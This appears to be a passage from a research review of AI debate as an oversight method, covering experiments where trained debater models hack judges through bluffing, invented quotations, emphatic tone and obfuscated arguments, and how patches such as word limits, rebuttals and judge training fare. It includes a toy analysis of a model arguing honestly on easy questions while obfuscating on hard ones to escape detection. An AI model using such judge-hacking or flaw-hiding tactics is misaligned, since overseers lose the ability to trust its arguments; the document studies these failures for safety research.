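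The one experiment that used a protocol designed to counter obfuscation didn't get far enough to test it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small Llama models in prover-estimator debate, where a prover splits a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which of them to pursue, ideally one where the estimator is badly wrong. According to the abstract, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or fell into uninformative play, but the measurements mostly show that the models failed to learn. The prover barely changed its behavior, its reward stayed near or below zero, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%.

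In the sample transcript from Guan and Hou, the smaller claims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and the estimator's estimates are close to 50% at every level. The main run lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only once every five rounds, so the prover received at most about 20 updates. Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow to save computing power and did not measure obfuscation. Their result is some evidence of how hard this protocol is to train with small models, but almost none about whether it prevents obfuscated arguments.

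Nobody measured obfuscation in the other experiments either. Kenton and colleagues identified what the debaters had learned through a partly automated reading of transcripts, which would catch bluffs much more easily than obfuscation. They also say that they don't fully understand which hacking behaviors debate prevents. Some of the wrong solutions that the judge accepted could have contained honest mistakes that the critic failed to find, and the published results don't separate these from wrong solutions that the judge accepted because of their style.

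One example from Arcadia Alignment suggests that such cases occur even in short debates. A program for a contest problem used a search method that can miss the best answer. The critic, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model working without private reasoning, correctly identified the search as the weak point but couldn't find an input on which the program failed. It tried a specific case, found that the program got it right, and then said only that a larger case might break it. Choosing the most persuasive of many critiques didn't help, because none contained a working counterexample. The opponent of a full obfuscated argument would be worse off than this critic, because it wouldn't know which part to suspect.

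The best evidence that obfuscation is hard to learn comes from the Gemini debates with the standard judge and short critiques. The proposer stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and the judge's accuracy stayed about the same for the rest of the run, even though the proposer could write solutions of any length and still had an incentive to find new ways to win. If it learned to hide errors from its opponent on these problems, which a high-school student can solve in a page or two, it did so too rarely to noticeably change the judge's accuracy.

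## What happened when exploits were closed during optimisation

In the Gemini experiment, adding a critic stopped the impersonation that a lone proposer had learned, and limiting the critic's word count stopped it from winning by writing at length. The exploits that remained after these patches gained the debaters little. Other patches worked less well, and a few made the judge easier to fool.

### A critic with a word limit

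Kenton and colleagues tried limiting the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words. They told the critic the limit and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning. They also warned the judge that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed without a limit, as we should expect once nearly every solution loses, whether or not it is correct. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it reads the solution before choosing an attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

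With a limit, the judge's MCC held up for much longer than in the single-player baseline, where it fell steadily. The proposer's accuracy also peaked higher.

| Training method | Peak proposer accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% |
| Debate with short critiques | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the baseline and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they say this is overconfident. The estimate treats several attempts at one problem as independent, but if a problem is hard, all the attempts tend to fail. The 45% is also uncertain because the answer-key figure comes from a single run.

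A gain of two points is small, and it probably matters more that the baseline kept getting worse after its peak while debate stayed close to its best. Kenton and colleagues could find each peak only by using the answer key, and a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop.

The main drawback was that debate took more steps to reach its peak, because its learning rate was lower and the model spent half of its training on critiques. The two roles may also interfere with each other when one model plays both, and using two models would double the memory needed.

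### What the critic did with 100 words

Under the limit, the critic mostly either pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Pointing out gaps often convinced the judge, while quibbling occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

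One transcript, from about two thirds of the way through training, shows a short critique successfully explaining a fairly subtle mistake. The problem gives two sums of ratios of three positive numbers, which together equal 8, and asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer found a lower bound of about 3.62 for one of the sums and assumed that the sum could reach it. Four sentences were enough for the critic to explain that no three positive numbers give that value. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

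In another transcript, the critic bluffed by claiming that a correct solution contradicted itself on a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

Kenton and colleagues still worry that a short critique can't explain some subtle errors well enough for the judge to follow. Their scoring rule makes judging harder because the verdict depends only on the final answer. A judge who accepts that one step is wrong must still decide whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem to find out. In the transcript about the two sums, the judge tried at length to find the true minimum, failed, and ruled against the proposer because of the faulty step. That verdict was right, but the same reasoning would have led the judge to reject a correct answer with a faulty derivation.

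Training curves and peaks were similar under all three word limits, so there is no sign that 50 words was too few for these problems. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. These runs don't show what an honest critic could do with 1,000 words, because the critics with unlimited space used it to hack the judge. Word limits are therefore most worrying for longer tasks, where a critic may need only a few words to point out an error but pages to prove it.

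### Giving the proposer a reply

Kenton and colleagues tested a rebuttal round with the weakened judge. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the proposer became almost as accurate as it did with the standard judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but fell at about the same rate once the proposer could reply. Kenton and colleagues suggest the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a lower starting level does slow learning. The proposer can keep learning for a long time from a mediocre judge that doesn't get worse, but will eventually learn the wrong things from a good judge that does.

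With the standard judge, the rebuttal brought no benefit in preliminary runs. Including it also spreads training over three turns, so only about a third of each batch trains the model to write solutions. In the earlier transcripts, the proposer used its rebuttal to bluff in capital letters.

Kenton and colleagues can accept a good deal of bluffing because they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and say a critic that lies can still be doing its job. They were still disappointed by how many of the critic's arguments were silly and superficial.

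### Patches that didn't help

Two other patches were meant to make judging easier without adding an opponent. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The proposer hacked the judge faster than in the baseline, although Kenton and colleagues had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one.

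The judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness, and often it had to, because both solutions were correct or both were wrong. If 70% of solutions are correct and the two in a pair are independent, this happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. The judge still has to pick a winner, so style can decide all of those comparisons. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the share even higher.

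The other patch made the proposer write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics. Barnes and Christiano had found short claims useful in debates between people, but there an opponent chose which claim to examine, while here the judge had to find the bad step alone.

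Preliminary debates that allowed draws also did no better than the baseline. Anthropic had proposed something similar in its fall 2023 progress update on debate. A debate would end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, so that the judge wouldn't have to rule on an obfuscated argument. Kenton and colleagues don't say why draws didn't help in their setting, and their short mathematics problems didn't test whether draws help against obfuscation.

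A more direct way to stop a critic from bluffing is to reward it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with an answer key and a frozen proposer. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to move from its first impression. So the critic could recognize wrong solutions better than it could get the judge to reject them, and a rule that makes critics honest wouldn't by itself make them persuasive.

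### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Arcadia Alignment tested critics and rebuttals using best-of-n selection. Its debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without private reasoning, and its main judge was the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no". The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. Sonnet usually got each question wrong but sometimes got it right.

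The selection works from the inside out. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each one. The judge reads every solution together with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is correct. If J(a, c) is that probability for solution a and critique c, the value of the solution is

V(a) = Σ P(c | a) J(a, c),

where P(c | a) is the probability that the critic uses critique c. An unoptimized critic uses all 50 equally often. A best-of-m critic draws m of them and keeps the one that leaves the judge least convinced by the solution. Best-of-n selection then picks the proposer's solution according to these values.

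An example with invented numbers shows why this should help. A correct solution scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 after three different critiques. A wrong one scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, because only the third critique finds the bug.

| How the judge scores the solutions | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Average over all critiques | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.66 | 0.51 |

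Without a critic, the proposer would submit the wrong solution. An unoptimized critic is just enough to make the correct solution score higher, and optimizing the critic widens the gap. This result would change if the critic also had a bluff that cut the correct solution's score to 0.1, since optimization would select the bluff as readily as a real counterexample.

Most of the improvement came from adding a critic. On the programming questions, where selection with the judge alone had led to judge hacking, a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. The critic also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. But replacing the unoptimized critic with a best-of-10 critic made no measurable difference to average accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

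The rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles, but on Lean proofs it lowered accuracy while the proposer won more often. A likely reason is that the judge couldn't run Lean. If the critic says that a theorem the proof relies on doesn't exist and the proposer replies that it does, the judge can't check and may believe whoever sounds more certain. On code, the proposer can trace the program on the critic's example, and the judge can follow the steps.

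Part of debate's benefit might have come from using more computation on each question. Arcadia Alignment checked this by giving a lone proposer as many thinking tokens as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more than debate. The main pattern also held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen more randomly.

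These experiments are expensive for a stand-in, at roughly $500 per question. Generating 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model. Each further round multiplies the number of calls, so it is impractical to study the deep debates in which obfuscated arguments would have the most opportunity to arise.

### Whether the critic needs training too

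Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a fixed critic is good enough. Kenton and colleagues found that debates with fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. A developer has to choose between a trained critic and a fixed one, which takes less compute and can't learn to bluff.

The amount of optimization is probably the most important difference. A frozen critic and a frozen judge form one fixed scoring system, and Kenton and colleagues expect strong enough optimization to find the flaws in any such system. In a long training run, the proposer can learn which kinds of mistake the critic overlooks and make more of them, whereas best-of-10 selection can't carry that learning from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimizing the critic may matter only once the proposer starts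 exploiting the frozen one.

Arcadia Alignment also scored every solution by averaging over 50 critiques from its unoptimized critic, so a bug that one critique in ten exposes would almost always lower the score. A proposer in training would more often face one critique at a time. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had very little effect except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

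The critic's skill may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested untrained critics on code and visual puzzles, using five pairs of debaters and judges. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognizing correct and incorrect answers equally, and had no effect in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it. With only five pairs, this pattern could have other causes.

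Kenton and colleagues don't say which models they used as frozen critics or how those models compared with the judge. If the critics were no better than the judge, Elasky and colleagues' result would be enough to explain the failure. Even a good frozen critic could fall behind as the proposer improved.

Neither result is decisive. Kenton and colleagues describe their frozen-critic runs as preliminary and give no figures. Arcadia Alignment says its data can't show whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful, because the estimates get noisier as the selection relies on fewer critiques. The two findings would be consistent if a fixed critic helps early in training but loses its value as the proposer adapts. Testing this would require training one proposer against a frozen critic and another against a learning one, with the same judge, for long enough to see whether the first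 begins to hack. The Qwen experiment had no frozen-critic comparison, as its researchers acknowledge.

The evidence on rebuttals depends just as much on the setting. Elasky and colleagues removed rebuttals and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance. But their debaters hadn't learned to exploit anything, so there may have been few bluffs for the proposer to answer.

### Training the judge

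None of these patches change the judge. Developers could instead train the judge to resist the exploits the debaters have learned. In 2023, Anthropic planned to train the debaters and the judge at the same time, so that the judge would adapt as the debaters did.

Training a judge beforehand has already fixed one crude error. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that the model judge in an earlier study believed a lone persuader about 90% of the time, which made it hard to tell whether debate was good or the alternative was unusually bad. The follow-up work used a judge trained to give calibrated probabilities, so that about 70% of the claims it called 70% likely should be true, and debate still did better than the lone persuader.

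In the follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge never trained on the trained debaters' speeches. Its accuracy still rose by four percentage points, so a judge doesn't always need retraining as debaters improve. But these debaters had to quote from a story, which made it harder for them to mislead the judge.

A small image-classification experiment gives an idea of what training the judge during the game could achieve. An agent saw a whole image, named what it showed, and chose squares to reveal to a judge, which could see only four of the 36. When a lone agent played against a frozen judge, its answers became less accurate by 3% to 23%, depending on the set of images, as it got better at choosing squares. Adding an opponent that chose half of the squares prevented most of this decline.

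When the researchers trained the judge on the true labels as play went on, adding an opponent had no clear benefit. On handwritten digits, the lone agent was right about 94% of the time, and agents with an opponent 88% to 94% of the time. This suggests that an opponent and a better-trained judge can partly substitute for each other. The judge was a tiny network and the agents made no verbal arguments, so the result may not carry over to language models.

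The judge's training target also mattered. When the researchers trained the judge to predict whether the agent's claim was correct, instead of what the image showed, most of the agents ended up no better than chance, even though the judge's training score kept improving. This is worrying for debate training, where judges usually have to decide whether a claim is correct.

Getting labels to train the judge is the larger difficulty. A developer who had the right answers could train the proposer on them directly and would hardly need a debate. The judge could instead learn from problems with known answers and then rule on problems without them, but it might recognize only the exploits that debaters use when the answers are known. The judge may also remain easy to exploit after training. Guan and Hou updated their estimator in every round using labels from stronger models, but they report that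 the models still exploited its weaknesses or fell into uninformative play.

### Untested fixes and new failures

The Qwen researchers suggest two fixes for their critic's behaviour but haven't tested either. They would impose a large penalty on the critic whenever the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, to give the critic a reason to be honest. They would also have both sides write their final statements at the same time, to remove the advantage of speaking last.

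A penalty for spurious objections would make bluffing riskier, but someone has to decide which objections are spurious. If the judge decides, the proposer gains a new reason to call every objection baseless, as the Gemini proposer did with the weakened judge. A large penalty could also discourage honest objections. If a critic gains 1 point for an objection that succeeds and loses 3 for one ruled spurious, it should object only when it is more than 75% sure of winning the point. A critic that is certain a solution is wrong but has only an even chance of finding the mistake would say nothing, and obfuscated arguments put critics in that position.

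Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from tailoring its last attack to the proposer's last defense. They wouldn't fully stop the critic from agreeing at first and then attacking in its final statement, when the proposer can no longer answer. To prevent that, the judge would also have to ignore new objections in final statements. If the proposer speaks last, as in the Gemini rebuttal runs, it can answer these attacks, but it also does some bluffing.

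The Qwen researchers say it is unclear whether patches like these will eventually produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures will keep appearing. The Gemini runs partly support both possibilities. With the standard judge, the exploits seem to have ended after two patches, which left the critic with quibbles that rarely won a debate. With the weakened judge, the same two patches left a critic that invented quotations, often without being caught. The number of patches a protocol needs may therefore depend on how far the judge lags behind the debaters, a gap that will grow if developers keep the judge fixed while the debaters improve.

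## How to tell an obfuscated argument from an ordinary judge error

We can't tell from a wrong verdict alone why the judge got it wrong. If the judge approves the pull request with the hidden bug, the critic may have thought the code was fine, known that it was faulty without being able to find the bug, or named the right line and lost anyway. To separate these cases, we can check whether the critic could tell that the answer was wrong, whether it could locate the flaw, and whether the judge ignored a flaw that the critic had correctly shown.

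| Could the critic tell the answer was wrong? | Could it locate the flaw? | Did the judge ignore a flaw correctly shown? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not applicable | The critic missed the error |
| Yes | No | Not applicable | Possibly an obfuscated argument |
| Yes | Yes | No | The critic didn't explain the flaw properly, perhaps for lack of space |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The judge made an error, perhaps because of a cheap exploit |

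An argument is obfuscated only if the answers are "yes, no, not applicable" and the proposer can't locate the flaw. The answers alone don't prove obfuscation, because a proposer that plans a mistake and hides it well can produce them, and so can a critic that had too little time to look.

### How to answer the three questions

A critic's speech is poor evidence of whether the model could tell a correct answer from a wrong one, because most debate rules reward the critic for attacking every answer. Arcadia Alignment's prompt even forbade the critic to concede. Researchers can instead ask the same model, outside the debate, how likely the answer is to be correct, and compare its estimates with an answer key.

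Finding the mistake is a separate skill from recognizing a wrong answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a model to list the problems in a mathematical proof and give the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's, so the model could earn full reward on a flawed proof even if it invented the flaws it listed. They then added a second model, which checked whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. Its average quality rating for the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

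Researchers can check whether a critic found the real flaw by comparing its objections with errors that experts have already marked. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs, and gives a model credit on a flawed proof only if it finds the errors that matter. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has GPT 5.5 reduce each known error to one sentence that identifies, for example, the exact false statement or the missing condition, before deciding whether the model found the same error. Experts might not find the flaw in a long obfuscated argument, so debate researchers would probably have to plant a flaw and record its location.

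The result also depends on how many attempts the critic gets. Shao and colleagues found that a real problem in a flawed proof is more likely to be caught when the proof is read more times, and their most demanding tests used 64 readings per proof. One failed critique is much weaker evidence that a flaw is hard to find than 64 failed critiques are. If 64 independent attempts all miss a flaw, we can be about 95% confident that a single attempt finds it less than 5% of the time.

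### A critic trained on the right answers

The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with an answer key shows how easily the causes can be confused. It learned to classify solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge. When its reward depended on convincing the judge, it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judge was noisy or stubborn but didn't investigate further.

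A critic that couldn't locate flaws would produce much the same learning curves. It could classify a solution by solving the problem privately and comparing the final answers. But to convince the judge, it would have to explain what the proposer did wrong, and a judge can easily dismiss "I got a different answer". The critic would then classify solutions well but struggle to persuade the judge, even if the judge were consistent and open-minded.

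Three tests could separate these explanations.

| Test | If the judge is noisy | If the judge is stubborn | If the critic can't locate flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect many more votes per debate | The critic learns faster | Little change | Little change |
| Show the judge an expert's explanation of the flaw | More votes go the right way | Most votes stay the same | More votes go the right way |
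| Compare correct and wrong solutions | Slow progress on both | Slow progress on both | Slow progress mainly on wrong ones |

Noise could matter a lot with only eight votes. If each vote is close to a coin toss, the average of eight typically misses the true rate by about 18 percentage points, which would hide a five-point improvement from a critique. With 80 votes, the typical error is about six points.

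Obfuscation seems the least likely of the three causes here. A critic that has solved a short competition problem can usually see where its own working differs from the proposer's. The rule that only the final answer counts may also have slowed the critic down. Kenton and colleagues didn't analyze the transcripts of these runs in detail, so nobody has checked whether the critic was naming the right flaws.

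### When the critic can compute a counterexample

Arcadia Alignment found no overall benefit from choosing stronger critiques, but the results differed across its ten programming questions. A best-of-10 critic raised the proposer's accuracy on five questions and lowered it on one, abc374_e. Arcadia Alignment attributes the difference to whether the critic could compute a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong output.

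One published example concerns a random walk on a tree with N arms, each M steps long. The program had to compute how many steps the walker needs, on average, to visit every point. It used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gave the right answer for the sample input but is wrong in general. Two critiques included a check of the case N = 2 and M = 1, where the formula gives 6. In the weaker critique, the correct answer also came out as 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In the stronger one, it came out as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

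The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first end and then four more, on average, to reach the other. The winning critique therefore named an input that does break the program, but only through an arithmetic mistake that happened to lead to the right conclusion. The judge, which answered with a single word, accepted the critique. A similar mistake could make a correct program look wrong, and selecting for winning critiques would favor that mistake just as much.

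In the earlier case, question abc374_e, a critic suspected a program's search method but couldn't find an input that broke it. The program has to find the cheapest combination of two types of machine that can produce a given amount. Its ternary search compares two options and discards part of the range beyond the more expensive one, which is reliable only if costs fall and then rise. Costs may not follow that pattern, because you can only buy whole machines. The critic tried two examples and made arithmetic mistakes in both.

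The critic could have made a working counterexample by combining its first two examples. In the first, one type of machine makes 2 units and costs 3, and the other makes 3 units and costs 4. The second has a target of 9 units. The combined example has the following costs.

| Machines of the second type | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 |

The program compares 13 with 14, discards the option of buying three, and settles on 13 instead of 12.

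The critic had trouble locating this flaw, but nothing suggests that the proposer meant to hide it. The case is mild because the critic needed only a few lines of arithmetic to show the failure, and more time to reason would probably have been enough to find it. Arcadia Alignment notes that critics without private reasoning often raise several false flaws before reaching a real one, which makes the judge suspicious.

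The loss of accuracy on this question also has an ordinary explanation. If no critique contains a counterexample, selection can only favor the critique that sounds most damaging, which may count against correct programs as much as wrong ones.

### Critics that know more than the judge

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues give a clearer view of what the critic believed, because the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. Critics and judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. For correct answers, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), using the same counts as the MCC. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, treating wrong answers as the positive class. A perfect classifier has a macro-F1 of 1.

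The critics' scores in the table are derived from Elasky and colleagues' published error counts. The gain is that of debate over a proposer who defends its answer unopposed. The last column gives the share of correct debate verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own, according to a model that reviewed the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Critic's score | Judge's score from the answer alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
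|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 14.0 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 0.90 | 0.72 | 14.0 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 15.7 points | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.4 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 points (not significant) | 53% |

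The critic's lead over the judge seems to matter, and one test supports this better than the comparison of five pairs. Elasky and colleagues kept the speeches from the first pair and replaced the judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The judge's own score rose to 0.80, and the gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points. The prompt also affects the gain. With the original judge, simpler instructions halved it to 7.3 points.

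In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, bringing the total to eight combinations of models and task. Debate helped in five of them. One was the GPT-OSS pair on mathematics, where the judge scored 0.75 with a debate and 0.68 when the proposer defended itself unopposed. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it read only the solution, so debate did no better there than leaving out the proposer's defense.

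In these data, the Gemini critic recognized 78% of wrong answers and the larger Qwen critic 73%, but the Opus critic recognized only 49%. Wrong answers that the critic endorsed were missed errors, not obfuscated arguments. The transcript review suggests that critics missed these errors because they usually checked the answer against the proposer's own rule or assumptions instead of the original problem.

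Elasky and colleagues didn't score whether critics had located the real flaw, so we can't tell from their figures how often obfuscation occurred. In one transcript, though, the judge made an ordinary error by dismissing a correct counterexample. A GPT-OSS critic pointed out that a program fails when its input is 0. The right output is 1 and the program prints 4, but the critic mistakenly said it prints 0. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, claiming it had a special rule for 0, which it didn't.

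More often, the judges trusted the critic too much. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, for three pairs of models, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.78 to 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.47 to 0.56 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly just accepted the critic's view, despite instructions to check the solution themselves.

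### Vague doubt about a correct argument

A judge that trusts the critic without checking would reject many obfuscated arguments, because the critic could just say that something is wrong. But a dishonest critic could defeat a long, correct argument in the same way, as Barnes and Christiano warned.

Unlike vague doubt, the false objections that Elasky and colleagues found were specific enough for a judge to check. In one transcript, the critic stepped through a correct program, forgot to reduce a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. Running the program would have shown the mistake. In another, the critic misread a 6 in a grid as a 7.

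Checking steps at random barely helps the judge tell a correct argument from an obfuscated one. In the earlier example with one false claim among 1,024, the judge would have to check 512 claims for an even chance of finding it.

A rule against vague objections would stop the bluff, but it would also keep an honest critic from objecting to an obfuscated argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) uses such a rule, generally giving zero to a critique that says only "The position does not justify its claims." By contrast, one of Kenton and colleagues' prompts told a critic that couldn't find an error to point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed attention, and not to call the solution correct, since the critic might have missed something. A critic following that prompt would say much the same thing whether the solution was correct or obfuscated.

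In prover-estimator debate, the critic wins if neither side can locate a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a correct argument will therefore lose if its conclusion depends on very small differences in the probabilities of many claims. They say this is unavoidable because their protocol can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones.

A critic's record over many debates can show whether its vague doubts are evidence of a flaw, which a single transcript can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a set of long arguments are wrong and contain a flaw the critic can't find. An honest critic expresses vague doubt about 80% of the wrong arguments and 10% of the correct ones, so the arguments it doubts are wrong 77% of the time. If a bluffing critic doubts every argument, that figure is only 30%, the base rate, so the judge learns nothing from its doubt. The correct and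 wrong arguments should be equally long and complicated, or a critic could earn a good record by doubting anything long.

The critic's private estimates provide another test. An honest critic that calls an argument probably wrong should also give it a low probability of being correct when asked outside the debate, whereas a bluffing critic may rate it as sound. Researchers would have to reward those estimates for accuracy, separately from the debate reward, which encourages the critic to doubt everything. They would also need arguments whose correctness they already know, and a critic that is honest about those may not be honest about questions nobody can check.

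## When closing exploits favours honesty and when it favours obfuscation

Closing an exploit changes which arguments win. Further training then moves the debaters towards whichever strategy wins most often among those they use often enough for training to reinforce. Closing an easy exploit therefore leads to honesty only if honest play is among these strategies and wins more often than the others.

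### What a patch does to the payoffs

In the toy model, debaters win 55% of debates with honest play, 75% with an emphatic tone and 85% with obfuscation. If a developer changes the judge before training so that an emphatic tone wins only 45%, obfuscation becomes the most common strategy after about 46 time units instead of 92. If the same change also cuts obfuscation's win rate to 45%, obfuscation never overtakes honest play.

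Obfuscation catches up with honesty at time 46 with or without the first patch. The patch only removes the emphatic tone, which would otherwise have outnumbered both.

Developers will usually discover an exploit only after the debaters have learned it. By time 60, tone accounts for 96% of the debater's behavior, obfuscation for 4% and honest play for 0.06%. If the developer then stops the judge from rewarding tone, obfuscation takes over within about eight time units. Even if the patch cuts both tone and obfuscation to 45%, honest play takes another 74 time units to become the most common strategy. A developer who finds an exploit late may do better to fix it and restart training from an earlier version of the model.

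Honest play won't win 55% of debates on every question, either. Let a be the chance that the proposer finds the correct answer when it tries. Suppose the judge accepts correct answers with probability c, ordinary wrong answers with probability w, and obfuscated arguments with probability o. Trying to answer correctly then pays better than obfuscating when

ac + (1 − a)w > o.

With invented values of 0.9 for c, 0.1 for w and 0.6 for o, honest play does better than obfuscation only on questions that the proposer can solve more than 62.5% of the time. A patch that lowers o to 0.3 reduces that threshold to 25%. But a patch that only helps the critic catch ordinary mistakes, and so reduces w to zero, raises the threshold from 62.5% to 67%, because failed honest attempts then never win.

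A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones can argue honestly on the easy ones and obfuscate on the hard ones. Suppose it can solve half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With the original values, this mixed strategy wins 71% of debates, compared with 54% for honesty on every question and 60% for obfuscation on every question. A developer who measured accuracy only on questions with known answers, which tend to be easier, might miss the obfuscation.

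The patches from earlier experiments differ in how they affect obfuscation.

| Patch | Effect on cheap exploits | Effect on obfuscated arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit on critiques | Stops the critic from winning by length | Leaves the proposer's argument as long as before and gives the critic less room to explain a flaw |
| Word limit on the whole debate | Stops padding by either side | Makes hiding a flaw harder, but also rules out long honest arguments |
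| Automatic quote checks | Stop invented quotations | None |
| Recursive debate about one claim at a time | Stops evasion and changes of subject | Lets a short debate rest on a huge argument |
| Judge gives weight to vague doubts | Makes it easier for a critic to bluff | Makes obfuscation pay less |

Recursive debate is the clearest case of a patch that favors obfuscation, even with a word limit on each statement. A limit helps more against obfuscation when the proposer has to state its whole case at once, but the developer then gives up the long arguments that recursive debate was meant to allow.

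### Reasons to expect honesty

Honest play improves with practice on questions that a model can learn to answer. Each improvement in the model's skill raises *a* in the inequality above, and each successful patch lowers the reward for some kind of dishonesty.

The proposer that Kenton and colleagues instructed to give wrong answers seems to have followed this path when it returned to correct solutions. However, it also returned to them when it had no critic, so debate can't be the only cause.

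Honesty also didn't always last. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy rose. Then it learned to hack the judge. Solving problems was the easiest way to improve at first, but it didn't bring the highest reward in the long run.

Kenton and colleagues call the experiment "a relatively mild stress test". An instruction in a prompt is easy to train away, but a habit of misleading people learned in earlier training might be harder to correct, and they leave testing this to future work. The starting model could also solve nearly two thirds of the problems, so it already had a good alternative to lying. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions on which honest attempts usually fail.

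Obfuscation may also be harder to learn than the original human experiments suggested. Barnes has since suggested that people may be able to construct obfuscated arguments only in particular circumstances, which researchers could learn to recognize. Such an argument has to spread its chance of error over many small claims, which is easy when the claims concern the possible factors of a huge number but may often be hard.

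Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater that always defends the right answer can still choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what framing. It could use these choices to influence what the judge learns beyond the verdict. In the pull request example, a proposer could correctly defend the code while steering the judge towards a favorable view of an unrelated product, and neither the proposer's accuracy nor the judge's would reveal this.

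### Reasons to expect obfuscation

If reviewers read transcripts and patch whatever looks like cheating, the surviving exploits will increasingly be ones that don't look like it, even if these were rare at first. They include obfuscated arguments, but also appeals to prejudices that the reviewers share with the judge. So repeated patching may push debaters towards exploits that reviewers can't see, but not necessarily towards obfuscated arguments specifically.

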